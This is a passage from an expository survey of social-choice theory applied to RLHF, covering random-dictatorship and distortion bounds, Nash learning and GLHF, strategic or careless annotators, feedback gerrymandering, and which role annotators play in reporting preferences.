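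The rule also protects users who report nothing, provided that every user has the same chance in the draw. For a panel of one, the bound of 3 − 2k/n for random panels becomes 3 − 2/n, because that person's choice raises the average cost by at most twice their distance from the best outcome. Anshelevich and Postl (2015), in *Randomized Social Choice Functions Under Metric Preferences*, proved that this bound is exact. Suppose 999 users are at one outcome and the last user is just over halfway to a second. The draw picks the last user once in 1,000 times, but it then selects the second outcome, which costs almost 2,000 times as much as the first. The expected cost is therefore 2.998 times the lowest possible.

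If everyone's ideal outcome is available, the ratio is below 2. A developer choosing between a few trained models can therefore improve the guarantee by training models that cover more of users' positions.

A biased pool weakens the guarantee. If it over-represents some users by a factor of up to w, the person drawn can be, on average, up to w times as far from the best outcome as the average user, so the bound becomes 1 + 2w, or 5 when w is 2. A larger panel doesn't improve the expected result, because drawing one member of a random panel is the same as drawing one random user. The bound is about 3 whether the panel has five members or 500. On a line, by contrast, taking the median of five random users lowers the ratio from 2 to 1.22.

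Still, a bound of 3 is good for so little information. *Beating Metric Distortion 3 by Randomizing over Two Candidates* (Seddighin and Seddighin, 2026) summarises the known bounds for rules that have every user's full, honest ranking. No deterministic rule can guarantee a distortion below 3, so choosing a random user's favourite gives as good a guarantee, in expectation, as the best deterministic rule. The best known lottery has a distortion of 2.1248, and no lottery can go below 2.1126. Seddighin and Seddighin also proved that a lottery between two outcomes can always get below 3. The improvement they prove is tiny in general, but if half of users share a favourite, such a lottery has a distortion of at most 7/3.

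If the outcomes do lie on a line but the developer can only choose from a fixed list, a different lottery beats both the median and a single random user. Suppose the only trained models are at 0 and 100, just under half of users are at 0, and the rest are just above 50. The median vote is for 100, but the total distance from users to 100 is about three times the total distance to 0. Feldman, Fiat and Golomb (2015), in *On Voting and Facility Location*, put the votes in order and draw one at random, with higher probabilities near the middle. This *spike* mechanism is strategyproof and has a ratio of 2 when all users vote. They also proved that no strategyproof lottery on a line has a lower ratio, even if people report their exact positions.

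### What a model does for each person

Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe a model by its effects on people instead of by its weights. They assume linear rewards and treat deployment as a series of queries, each with two possible answers. Let α be the difference between the two answers' features. A model with weights θ picks the first answer with the Bradley-Terry probability

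p = 1 / (1 + e^−α·θ).

The model's *impact* is the average of α × (p − 1/2) over the queries that users ask, a vector with one number for each feature. A person's average gain over a system that tosses a coin between the two answers is the sum of these numbers, each multiplied by the person's weight on that feature. Two models with the same impact are therefore equally good for every person, even if they answer individual queries differently.

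The feasible impacts, which a developer could produce by setting the probability p separately for each query, form a convex set. The main theorem is that a single set of weights can match any impact inside this set exactly, and any impact on its boundary as closely as the developer likes. The corners of the set are the impacts of models that always give the same answer to the same query, and each person's favourite impact is at a corner.

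### Voting on each query

In a query-by-query vote, each annotator's weights determine which of the two answers they vote for. Before the vote, the developer fixes a rule that turns the votes on a query into a probability for each answer. An extra vote must never make an answer less likely, and an answer that gets every vote must always win. Majority voting meets these conditions, and so does giving each answer a probability equal to its share of the vote.

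Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that every such rule is strategyproof. An annotator's total reward is a sum over queries, and on each query they can do no better than vote for the answer they prefer. An honest report casts all of these votes for the answers they prefer. Exaggerating doesn't help, because only the direction of a preference counts. The coordinate-wise median required the developer to be able to set each feature independently, but here the features can be linked in any way, because people vote on whole answers.

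Using vote shares as probabilities is the same as drawing a new annotator for each query. Each person's expected reward is the same as when one annotator is drawn for all queries, but the whole system doesn't depend on one draw. By the theorem on impacts, the developer can also train a single model that gives each person this expected reward, without storing a model for each annotator.

For example, suppose users ask three kinds of query and there are two annotators. The first has a weight of 3 on detail and 1 on warnings. The second has weights of −1 and −3. A model with weights of 0.43 and −0.90 has the same impact as drawing one of them at random:

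| How the first answer differs | Share of queries | Who prefers it | Chance of choosing it, random annotator | Chance of choosing it, single model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More detail | 1/2 | First annotator | 50% | 61% |
| More warnings | 1/4 | First annotator | 50% | 29% |
| More detail, fewer warnings | 1/4 | Both | 100% | 79% |

Each annotator gains 0.25 on average under either method. But on the third kind of query, the single model has a 21% chance of giving the answer that both annotators reject, and it makes up for this on the other queries. A developer who cares about particular answers, such as those about dangerous dosages, may find that unacceptable even though nobody's average is lower.

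Random answers also cause a practical problem when people can repeat a question. If two annotators in five would give the full dosage, a system that draws a new annotator each time gives it 40% of the time. Someone who asks five times has a 92% chance of getting it at least once, so the three annotators who wanted caution have little effect on a persistent user.

### Pooled RLHF as a sampled labeler

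Ordinary RLHF pools all the comparisons and ignores who made them. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, if annotators see the same mix of queries as users ask, the fitted model has the same impact as a system that answers each query by randomly picking one of the annotators who labeled it and copying that person's choice. With the earlier three-to-two split, the fitted model gives the cautious answer a probability of 0.6. With many queries and few features, the two systems still have the same impact but don't match on every answer, as in the table.

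The proof uses the fact that, at the best fit, the model's choice probabilities and the annotators' label frequencies have the same average once each is multiplied by α. That average determines the impact, so the two impacts are equal.

The result means that developers who pool their data are already using a lottery over annotators, weighted by how much each one labels. In the WebGPT project, five contractors provided about half of the data, so a model fitted this way would follow one of those five about half of the time.

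How much annotators can gain by lying depends on how consistent their honest choices are. If two answers differ in reward by 1, an honest annotator picks the better one only 73% of the time. By always picking it, they increase their influence on that query from 0.73 of a vote to a full vote. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that an annotator can always gain by exaggerating, and always gains more by exaggerating more. But at a difference of 5, an honest annotator already picks the better answer 99.3% of the time and has almost nothing to gain. As choices become deterministic, pooled RLHF approaches a strategyproof vote on each query. If each annotator also labels the same share of every kind of query, it approaches a random dictatorship.

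This result applies to a model that chooses answers with the fitted probabilities. Developers usually optimise harder than that, and the incentive to lie can then return even if the labels are deterministic. Suppose five annotators label the three kinds of query in the table. Three have weights (1, 3) on detail and warnings, one has (3, 1) and one has (−1, −3). The fitted weights are about 1.30 and 1.58. A system that always gives the higher-scoring answer then prefers more detail and more warnings. On the third kind of query, it rejects the answer with more detail and fewer warnings, which is the one the last annotator wants. If that annotator pretends to like detail, the fitted weights become about 2.68 and 2.56, and the system switches to that answer. Its answers to the other queries don't change, so the annotator loses nothing by lying.

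### An intense minority

Drawing an annotator at random can lose a lot of reward when a few people care much more than the rest. Suppose the choice on every query is between a full answer and a refusal. For one of five annotators, the full answer has a reward 9 points higher than the refusal, while for the other four the refusal has a reward 1 point higher. Averaged over all five, the full answer is worth 1 point more. The table also shows these preferences as distances, with the first annotator located at the full answer.

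| | Always answer fully | Always refuse | Random annotator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average gain over a coin toss | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.3 |
| Average distance from the outcome | 4 | 5 | 4.8 |

The random annotator does worse than a coin toss. Wojtowicz and colleagues proved that, with two or more features, a random dictatorship cannot guarantee any fixed positive share of the best possible gain, whatever probabilities the developer gives each person. In this sense the welfare loss is unbounded. A majority vote does even worse here, because it always refuses. No rule based only on votes can always make the best choice, since the votes would be the same if the first annotator's preference were worth 1 point instead of 9, and refusing would then be best.

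The bound of 3 on costs still holds, because the random annotator's cost of 4.8 is only 1.2 times the lowest possible cost of 4. The random annotator loses 0.8 points per person compared with the best outcome, whether the developer measures costs or gains, but this loss is 20% of the lowest possible cost and 160% of the best possible gain.

The lowest achievable distance is large because a full answer and a refusal are 9 points apart for the first annotator, so each of the other four must have distances to them that add up to at least 9. Their two distances differ by only 1, so they are at least 4 from the refusal and 5 from the full answer. The distance model thus places people who hardly mind which answer they get far from both, which makes the loss look small in proportion. The bound of 3 is therefore of little use to a developer who wants to know how much of the achievable benefit a rule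 delivers.

Everyone can lose at once if each person has a strong minority preference on a different feature. In the earlier example where the median reversed a unanimous preference, a random dictatorship does better than the median but still leaves all three annotators worse off than coin tosses would.

### Losses in four datasets

Wojtowicz and colleagues estimated people's weights from real choices in four datasets and calculated how much of the best possible gain a random dictatorship would lose. The language-model preferences came from 2,387 annotators in Community Alignment. The other datasets covered who should receive a kidney, which organisations should receive donated food, and whom a self-driving car should spare in the Moral Machine survey.

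The *majority margin* on a query is the share of people on the larger side minus the share on the smaller side, so an 80 to 20 split has a margin of 0.60. The last column shows what the loss would be if the average preference were equally strong on every query and always agreed with the majority.

| Data | Measured loss | Average majority margin | Loss if all queries mattered equally |
|---|---|---|---|
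| Kidney allocation | 15.7% | 0.66 | 34% |
| Community Alignment | 26.0% | 0.60 | 40% |
| Food donation | 31.0% | 0.52 | 48% |
| Moral Machine | 41.8% | 0.41 | 59% |

The losses stayed low because people largely agreed. In the kidney and food data, people mostly wanted the same things, but to different degrees. People disagreed more about direction in the other two datasets, but the measured losses were still well below the values in the last column.

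The measured losses are lower because people agreed more on the queries that mattered most. On each query, a random annotator achieves a share of the best possible gain equal to the majority margin, counted as negative if the majority opposes the average preference. The overall share is the average of these figures, with more weight on queries where the average preference is stronger. In the example with one intense annotator, the majority opposed the average preference by a margin of 0.6, so the share was −60%.

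The data may understate the danger from minorities with intense preferences. The researchers had to infer the strength of preferences from choices, which barely distinguish extreme preferences from fairly strong ones, and they used a penalty that discourages large weights. The estimates are also rough, since the fitted weights predicted only about 60% of held-out choices in a check on 200 Moral Machine participants.

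All four figures are losses among the annotators, and a real system's users could be more divided. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove a guarantee for a wider population, but it covers choosing the model that maximises the annotators' average reward, a rule that isn't strategyproof. The guarantee also requires the annotators to be a random sample of that population. The expected loss then shrinks in proportion to 1/√k for k annotators.

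Random dictatorship, pooled RLHF and maximising average reward each left some Community Alignment annotators worse off than a coin toss would have. To address this, the paper sets a minimum gain for each annotator and maximises the average gain subject to that minimum. This lowered the average gain, mainly because of a few annotators who would otherwise have fallen below the minimum. The method gives such people extra weight, so annotators may have a reason to overstate how badly they would fare.

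### How much RLHF and Nash learning can lose

Some guarantees apply directly to users who were not asked, if the developer assumes honest answers. In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) suppose that each comparison comes from a fresh random user, whose utility for every answer is between 0 and 1. Users choose according to the Bradley-Terry model, with the utility difference multiplied by a number η. At η = 1, a user picks an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0 about 73% of the time, and at η = 5 about 99.3% of the time. They define distortion as the best possible average utility divided by the average utility the trained system achieves.

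If each user makes one comparison, no method can guarantee a distortion below

(η/2) / m,

where m is the margin by which users pick an answer worth 1 over an answer worth 0. This is 1.08 at η = 1, 2.53 at η = 5 and 5.00 at η = 10. More consistent users make the bound worse, because the choices then reveal less about how strongly people feel. Pooled RLHF has the opposite pattern for incentives, since more consistent choices leave less to gain from exaggerating.

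*Nash learning from human feedback* achieves this bound. It trains a system whose answers, on average, win at least half of their comparisons against those of any other system. With no limit on how far training can change the original model, the result is a *maximal lottery*, a voting rule that picks an answer at random with probabilities chosen to have this property. The guarantee has a short proof:

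1. Compare the system's answer with the best single answer. The system wins at least as often as it loses, so its average margin is at least 0.
2. If a user's utilities for the two answers are u and v, the Bradley-Terry margin is at most (η/2)u − mv.
3. Averaging over users, (η/2) times the system's average utility is at least m times the best answer's. The distortion is therefore at most (η/2)/m.

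RLHF does worse. Without a limit on how far training can change the model, RLHF's distortion is at least about η when η is large, and at most of order η². Developers normally impose such a limit, and the distortion can then grow exponentially with η. It can even be unbounded if the developer doesn't draw the two answers in each pair independently.

One cause, as Halpern and colleagues explain, is that a fitted reward model ranks answers by how often they beat the other answers in the comparisons. This is a version of a voting rule called the Borda count, and its result depends on which answers the developer includes. Suppose 60% of users prefer a refusal to a full answer and 40% prefer the reverse. With only these two answers, the refusal scores higher. The developer then adds a hedged answer, which the first group likes least and the second group ranks between the other two. The refusal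 now wins 60% of its comparisons, but the full answer wins 70%, because everyone prefers it to the hedged answer. RLHF switches to the full answer, while Nash learning keeps the refusal, which still beats each alternative in a majority vote.

Nash learning isn't strategyproof, however. With the rankings of Ana, Ben and Cleo, a majority prefers refusing to each of the other options, so the system refuses. If Ben falsely ranks refusing last, the majority preferences form a cycle and the system gives each of the three answers a third of the time. If he values hedging, his first choice, at 1, refusing at 0.4 and a full answer at 0, the false ranking raises his expected utility from 0.4 to 0.47.

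The guarantees also depend on the assumptions about utility. If dissatisfaction is a distance and people always choose the closer answer, Seddighin and Seddighin report that maximal lotteries have a distortion of 3. A developer who uses the choice of one randomly drawn user gets essentially the same guarantee and gives nobody a reason to lie.

### Guarantees for named groups

An average over all users can hide poor results for some of them. Brodkey, Tamez and Roth (2026), in *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment*, extend Nash learning to a list of groups, possibly overlapping, that the developer names in advance, such as age groups or people with a certain setting switched on. Their method, GLHF, answers each user according to the groups they belong to. With enough comparisons, its distortion is at most (η/2)/m for every group at once, compared with the best fixed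 way of answering that group.

The method requires one comparison from each user in a random sample. It also requires users' group labels, both in training and in use. It doesn't require the sizes of the groups, but small groups need more data. For the same statistical error, a group with 1% of users requires about 100 times as many comparisons in total as a group that includes everyone. The number of comparisons required grows only with the logarithm of the number of groups.

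If nearly everyone in a group has the same favourite answer and training can select it, the distortion for that group approaches 1. In a test that used people's ratings of four coffees and simulated one comparison per person, the worst-off group had a distortion of 1.08 under GLHF and 1.28 under ordinary Nash learning.

GLHF doesn't help a developer who must give everyone the same answers, as may be necessary for dosages that some people think nobody should receive. With only one group, GLHF amounts to Nash learning, so people can manipulate it in the same way.

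In the table, the bounds on utility use the Bradley-Terry model with utilities between 0 and 1.

| Method | Incentive property | Welfare bound | What the developer must know about users |
|---|---|---|---|
| One random user's favourite | Strategyproof for any preferences | Expected cost at most 3 times the lowest; no guaranteed share of the best gain in reward | Nothing about preferences, but every user must have the same chance in the draw |
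| Majority vote on each query | Strategyproof if rewards are linear | No guaranteed share of the best gain in reward | How often users ask each kind of query, and that the panel represents them |
| Pooled RLHF that follows the fitted probabilities | Strategyproof only as labels become deterministic | In that limit, no guaranteed share of the best gain in reward | The same as for the majority vote |
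| RLHF that maximises the fitted reward | Manipulable | Distortion from about η to order η²; exponential in η or unbounded if training must stay close to the original model | Comparisons from a random sample of users, and η to calculate the bound |
| Nash learning | Manipulable | Distortion at most (η/2)/m, the best possible with one comparison per user | The same as for RLHF that maximises the fitted reward |
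| GLHF | Manipulable | Distortion at most (η/2)/m for every named group | The same as for Nash learning, plus each user's groups |

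## Checking the reports: strategy, carelessness and whom annotators speak for

Strategyproofness removes the incentive to lie only for annotators who want the final model to be close to their own ideal. Annotators may instead want money or influence, answer without much thought, or try to predict what other people would like. The median gives such annotators no reason to report their own ideal.

### How much steering there is

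No published study appears to document annotators, alone or in organised groups, misreporting their preferences to steer a reward model. Kleine Buening and colleagues argue from theory that annotators have a motive to do so. Hao and Duan (2024), in *Online Learning from Strategic Human Feedback in LLM Fine-Tuning*, add examples from other fields, such as weather forecasters who exaggerate the chance of rain to gain influence over a combined forecast. The lack of documented cases isn't very reassuring, because misreporting is hard to detect when only one contractor judges a comparison and a false answer looks the same as an honest minority view.

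The closest experimental evidence comes from the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and neither gets anything if the other refuses. *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making* (Treiman, Ho and Kool, 2024) reports five studies in which people changed how they played to teach an AI the behaviour they wanted. Each study had roughly 200 to 300 participants, according to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training AI*. An earlier paper by the same researchers, *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, reported that people would give up money to make an AI fairer. People evidently do use their answers to shape an AI, but these participants were showing it what they wanted it to learn, which is closer to honest reporting than to exaggeration.

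There is better evidence that workers lie for money. *Truthful Online Preference Aggregation for LLM Fine-Tuning in Mobile Crowdsourcing* (Hao and Duan, 2026) cites studies of Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, where many workers falsely claimed a demographic background, past experience or ownership of a device to get into better-paid tasks. A developer who recruits such workers may have a less representative panel than it thinks.

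An organised group may be able to shift the median without lying. Suppose two activists who really want full answers replace the annotators at 10 and 20. The reports become 30, 70, 90, 100 and 100, and the median moves from 30 to 90. Every report is honest, so the developer has to prevent this through recruitment.

Whoever assigns the work can also steer a model. Suppose Alice is stricter than Bob about health, and Bob is stricter than Alice about politics. If Alice judges the health answer and Bob the political one, the developer gets more "unsafe" labels than if they swap. Liu, Guo and Conitzer (2026), in *Feedback Gerrymandering*, simulated this with recorded judgments of chatbot responses, using people's past judgments to decide who would judge what. Each of 104 people judged three responses, and three people judged each response. In one split of the data, the trained model flagged 72%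 of new responses as unsafe, compared with 16% under assignments that ignored past judgments. In another split, the figures were 5% and 0%.

This method depends on people being stricter about some topics than others. Someone who is equally strict about everything has the same effect on the total whichever items they judge. With a small panel, a developer can prevent the problem by having everyone judge every item. Otherwise, it can make some of the assignments using a public rule that ignores past judgments. When Liu and colleagues tried this with ratings of road hazards, it narrowed the gap between models steered towards high scores and those steered towards low scores.

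### When annotators want their own answer adopted

In Hao and Duan's 2024 model, annotators want influence for its own sake, and under the median rule only the person whose report is the median has any. Suppose three annotators have peaks at 10, 30 and 90. If they all report honestly, the developer adopts 30. If the annotator at 90 reports 25 instead, the reports are 10, 25 and 30, and the developer adopts 25. This annotator now has the median report, but the outcome is further from their peak, so someone who cared about the outcome would never do this.

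The annotator at 30 can respond by reporting 20, which makes 20 the median. As long as the three reports aren't all the same, someone can gain by moving between the other two. If all three report the same number, anyone who changes their report is no longer the median and loses their chance of being chosen. The reports can therefore settle at any number, whatever the annotators' peaks are. Hao and Duan prove that reporting the same number is an equilibrium for any number of annotators. This doesn't contradict Moulin's theorem, which assumes that people care about the outcome.

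Developers can create this motive by accident. OpenAI screened applicants for InstructGPT annotation work for agreement with its researchers, with a soft cutoff of 75% according to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*. This gave anyone who wanted the job a reason to guess the researchers' answers. Rewarding accuracy can also encourage misreporting. In an example from Hao and Duan's 2026 paper, workers report the probability of an event, and the outcome is scored as 1 if the event occurs and 0 if it doesn't. A worker gets a weight of 1 if their report is within 0.2 of the outcome, 0.5 if it is within 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Someone who believes the probability is 0.6 can expect a weight of 0.3 if they report that belief, but a weight of 0.6 if they report 0.8 instead.

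Hao and Duan's own scheme avoids this by using squared errors. In each round, annotators report the probability that one answer is better than another. The developer combines the reports in a weighted average and later observes an outcome of 1 or 0. It then updates each annotator's weight:

new weight = old weight × (1 − α × average of (report − outcome)²),

where α sets how severely the rule punishes errors. If an annotator believes the probability is 0.6 and reports r, their expected squared error is

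0.6(1 − r)² + 0.4r² = (r − 0.6)² + 0.24,

which is lowest at r = 0.6. Honesty therefore gives the largest expected weight. But an annotator's influence depends on their share of the total weight, which also depends on how well the others do. Suppose there are two annotators with equal weights, α is 0.5 and the other annotator reports 1. Someone who thinks the chances are even then gets the largest expected share by reporting about 0.51 instead of 0.5. The distortion is small, but the proof of truthfulness doesn't cover this motive.

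Hao and Duan also compare the squared error of the combined forecast with that of the best single annotator. With N annotators and T rounds, the average difference is at most

3√(ln N / (2T)).

This bound shrinks slowly. With five annotators and one round a week, it takes 116 weeks to fall below 0.25, the squared error of a developer who ignored the annotators and always used 0.5. The scheme can work faster in practice. In a 2026 simulation with five workers, the most accurate one had over 90% of the total weight by the 500th round.

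The 2026 paper keeps the same weighting rule and adds results for harder conditions. If the observed outcome is wrong with probability ε, a worker's best report is at most ε from their true belief. Another version of the scheme collects only one worker's report per round, choosing each worker with probability proportional to their weight. The paper's result about the median is narrower than the 2024 result. It shows that the median can keep ignoring a worker who is always right, even when everyone is honest.

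These schemes require an outcome that the developer can check. The 2024 paper uses customers' experience of the trained system, while the 2026 paper uses facts such as whether a road was congested. No later measurement can show that 30 was the correct position on the refusal scale. The developer could ask annotators to predict which answer a random user will prefer, then check by asking that user. But the annotators would then be reporting forecasts instead of their own peaks.

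### Paying for effort

The median also gives annotators little reason to work carefully, because a careful report takes time and one person's report often doesn't change the outcome. Payments can help, depending on what the developer pays for.

Kleine Buening and colleagues note that several proposals for RLHF extend the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves mechanism. Much like the earlier payment rule for the midpoint, this mechanism charges people for the effect of their reports on everyone else. But an annotator who doesn't care about the outcome would report whatever led to the smallest charge.

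Another approach is to pay annotators a bonus when they agree with each other, which doesn't require a verified outcome. In its simplest form, this penalises honest minority views. If 60% of the other annotators choose answer A, someone who prefers B gets the bonus 40% of the time by answering honestly and 60% of the time by choosing A. Manyika, Wooldridge and Gan propose a more elaborate scheme, Acyclic Peer Agreement, in *Mechanism Design for Alignment via Human Feedback* to encourage both effort and honesty. They say they hope to prove that the scheme has three incentive properties they define, so developers can't rely on it yet.

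A developer could instead train a neural network to set the payments and then search for lies that would benefit an annotator. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) points out that a weak search can miss such lies where a stronger one would find them, and lists incentive guarantees among the field's open problems.

### Answers that change

Some annotators may have no stable peak to report. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, argue that developers should establish whether answers reflect real preferences before deciding how to combine them. They propose checking whether an annotator gives similar answers when:

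- the same item appears again later
- the wording changes but the meaning doesn't
- the options appear in a different order
- different items raise the same issue

The researchers applied the first two checks to existing data from PRISM, which contains people's ratings of chatbot responses, and PluriHarms, which contains 100 annotators' ratings of how harmful various prompts are. The same person rated two similar items at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale in 20% of 683 pairs from PRISM and 36% of 673 pairs from PluriHarms.

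One person rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions. Another rated the harm of a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems at 100, then rated a reworded version at 0. In PRISM, the researchers classified 44 cases in which someone rated an identical exchange inconsistently. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 and made one up on the spot in 14. There is less evidence on the effect of wording, only seven pairs of prompts, three of which had equivalent meanings.

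Inconsistent annotators also tended to be more permissive. When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent annotators from small samples of the PluriHarms data, the majority verdict on harmfulness flipped for 18.6% of prompts. They report in the abstract that this filtering moved mean ratings by over 13 points, but in their analysis 13.19 points is the gap between the more and less consistent halves of the annotators. If the halves are equally large, removing the less consistent one would move the overall mean by only about 6.6 points.

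Part of the link between consistency and strictness may be an artefact of the scale, because someone who rates every dangerous prompt at 100 is perfectly consistent, while someone who gives middling ratings has more room to vary. Ghafouri and colleagues also acknowledge that it is unclear whether filtering produces better reward models.

Filtering can also make the panel less representative. If the developer removes half of a pool that matched the users, the share of a group that remains can double, so the over-representation factor can reach 2. A factor of 2 raises the worst-case ratio for a panel of five from 1.22 to 2. This is a loss only if the people removed had preferences worth counting. A safer first step is to repeat a few questions and clarify any wording that produces inconsistent answers.

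### Careless reports and a median of five

Suppose one of our five annotators, picked at random, reports a random position between 0 and 100. The median moves by 13.5 points on average, and the mean by 7.0. The median moves more here, despite its usual resistance to extreme values, because nobody on this panel is between 30 and 70. Replacing any of the three lowest reports with a high one moves the median across that gap.

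Some careless annotators always give the same answer. If the annotator at 10 always picks the fullest response, their report becomes 100 and the median moves from 30 to 70. This annotator now acts as a phantom that the developer didn't choose, though the other four still can't gain by lying. With one or two careless annotators out of five, the median stays within the range of the honest reports, but with three it can be anywhere.

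How much random reports harm users who weren't asked depends on how much those users agree with each other. The table shows users' expected average distance from the panel's median. The panel consists of five randomly drawn users, each with the stated chance of reporting a random position.

| Chance that each report is random | 40% of users at 20, 60% at 80 | All users at 20 |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 27.8 | 0 |
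| 20% | 28.3 | 0.7 |
| 50% | 29.0 | 7.5 |
| Lowest possible distance | 24 | 0 |

Careless reports make little difference when users are divided, because a random panel already picks the wrong side fairly often. If users agree, carelessness is the only source of error. The worst-case ratio of 1.22 then no longer holds, because the lowest possible distance is 0 and any error makes the ratio infinite. The additive regret is still small if carelessness is rare, and it would be close to zero with 21 annotators and a 20% chance of random reports.

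### Whom annotators speak for

Consistency checks can't detect that annotators are answering different questions if each annotator is consistent. One might judge an answer by their own preferences, another by company policy and a third by what most people would accept. Two of the three roles in Coyne's *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* came up earlier: extending the developer's judgment, and exercising authority on behalf of the public. The third is providing evidence, either about facts or about a community's preferences. The table has four rows because it lists these two kinds of evidence separately, and its examples are Coyne's.

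| Role | What the annotator should report | Example | Is closeness to users' peaks the right goal? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extension | What the developer would decide | Whether the system should sound excited or neutral | No, the goal is to match the developer |
| Evidence about facts | What they believe is true | Whether a medication dosage is correct | No, the goal is accuracy |
| Evidence about preferences | Their own preference, as part of a representative sample, or a forecast of other people's | Whether repeating offensive song lyrics is acceptable | Yes, if the users are the relevant community |
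| Authority | What they think the system should do | Whether to take a stance on a political controversy | Yes, if the users are the public they represent |

A developer may need annotators in several of these roles for one medical question. Whether a dosage is correct is a matter of fact, and a user's wish for a different number shouldn't affect the answer. Reasonable people disagree about how fully to answer a risky question, and Coyne thinks either extension or authority can be appropriate for such questions. Extension keeps responsibility clearly with the developer, while authority gives the public a say in decisions that affect it. But even a representative panel has authority only if the developer agrees to be bound by its decision. If the developer sets hard limits with phantoms, the panel has authority only between those limits.

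The wording of the question can change the annotator's role. "Should the system be able to produce this?" calls for the annotator's own view, whereas "Would most people find this offensive?" calls for a forecast of other people's views, which is not the annotator's peak. Suppose an annotator's peak is 90 and they think the typical user's is 40. If they want the model to be close to 90, their best report under the median rule is 90, even though the developer asked for a forecast. If they don't care about the outcome, they have no reason to prefer reporting 40 to any other number. In both cases, the developer would need to reward accurate forecasts, for example with Hao and Duan's weights.

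The guarantees for random panels don't apply to forecasts either. In the population with 40% of users at 20 and 60% at 80, five random users might all believe that most people want caution, and so all report 20. That is on average 12 points further from users than the best outcome. A larger panel wouldn't help if everyone shared this mistaken belief. But annotators who differ from the users can still forecast well, which makes forecasts attractive when the only available pool is biased. The developer can check the forecasts by asking a random sample of users about some of the same answers.

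Vague instructions can mix the roles without anyone noticing. Coyne points out that OpenAI told InstructGPT annotators to make sure outputs were "helpful, truthful, and harmless" without saying whose standards to apply. Suppose the annotators who reported 20 and 30 on our panel were guessing company policy, and their own peaks are both at 80. The median of the five true peaks is then 80, not 30. Neither annotator was lying or careless, and both might give the same answers if asked again. The developer could have avoided the error by asking annotators how fully they themselves thought the system should answer.
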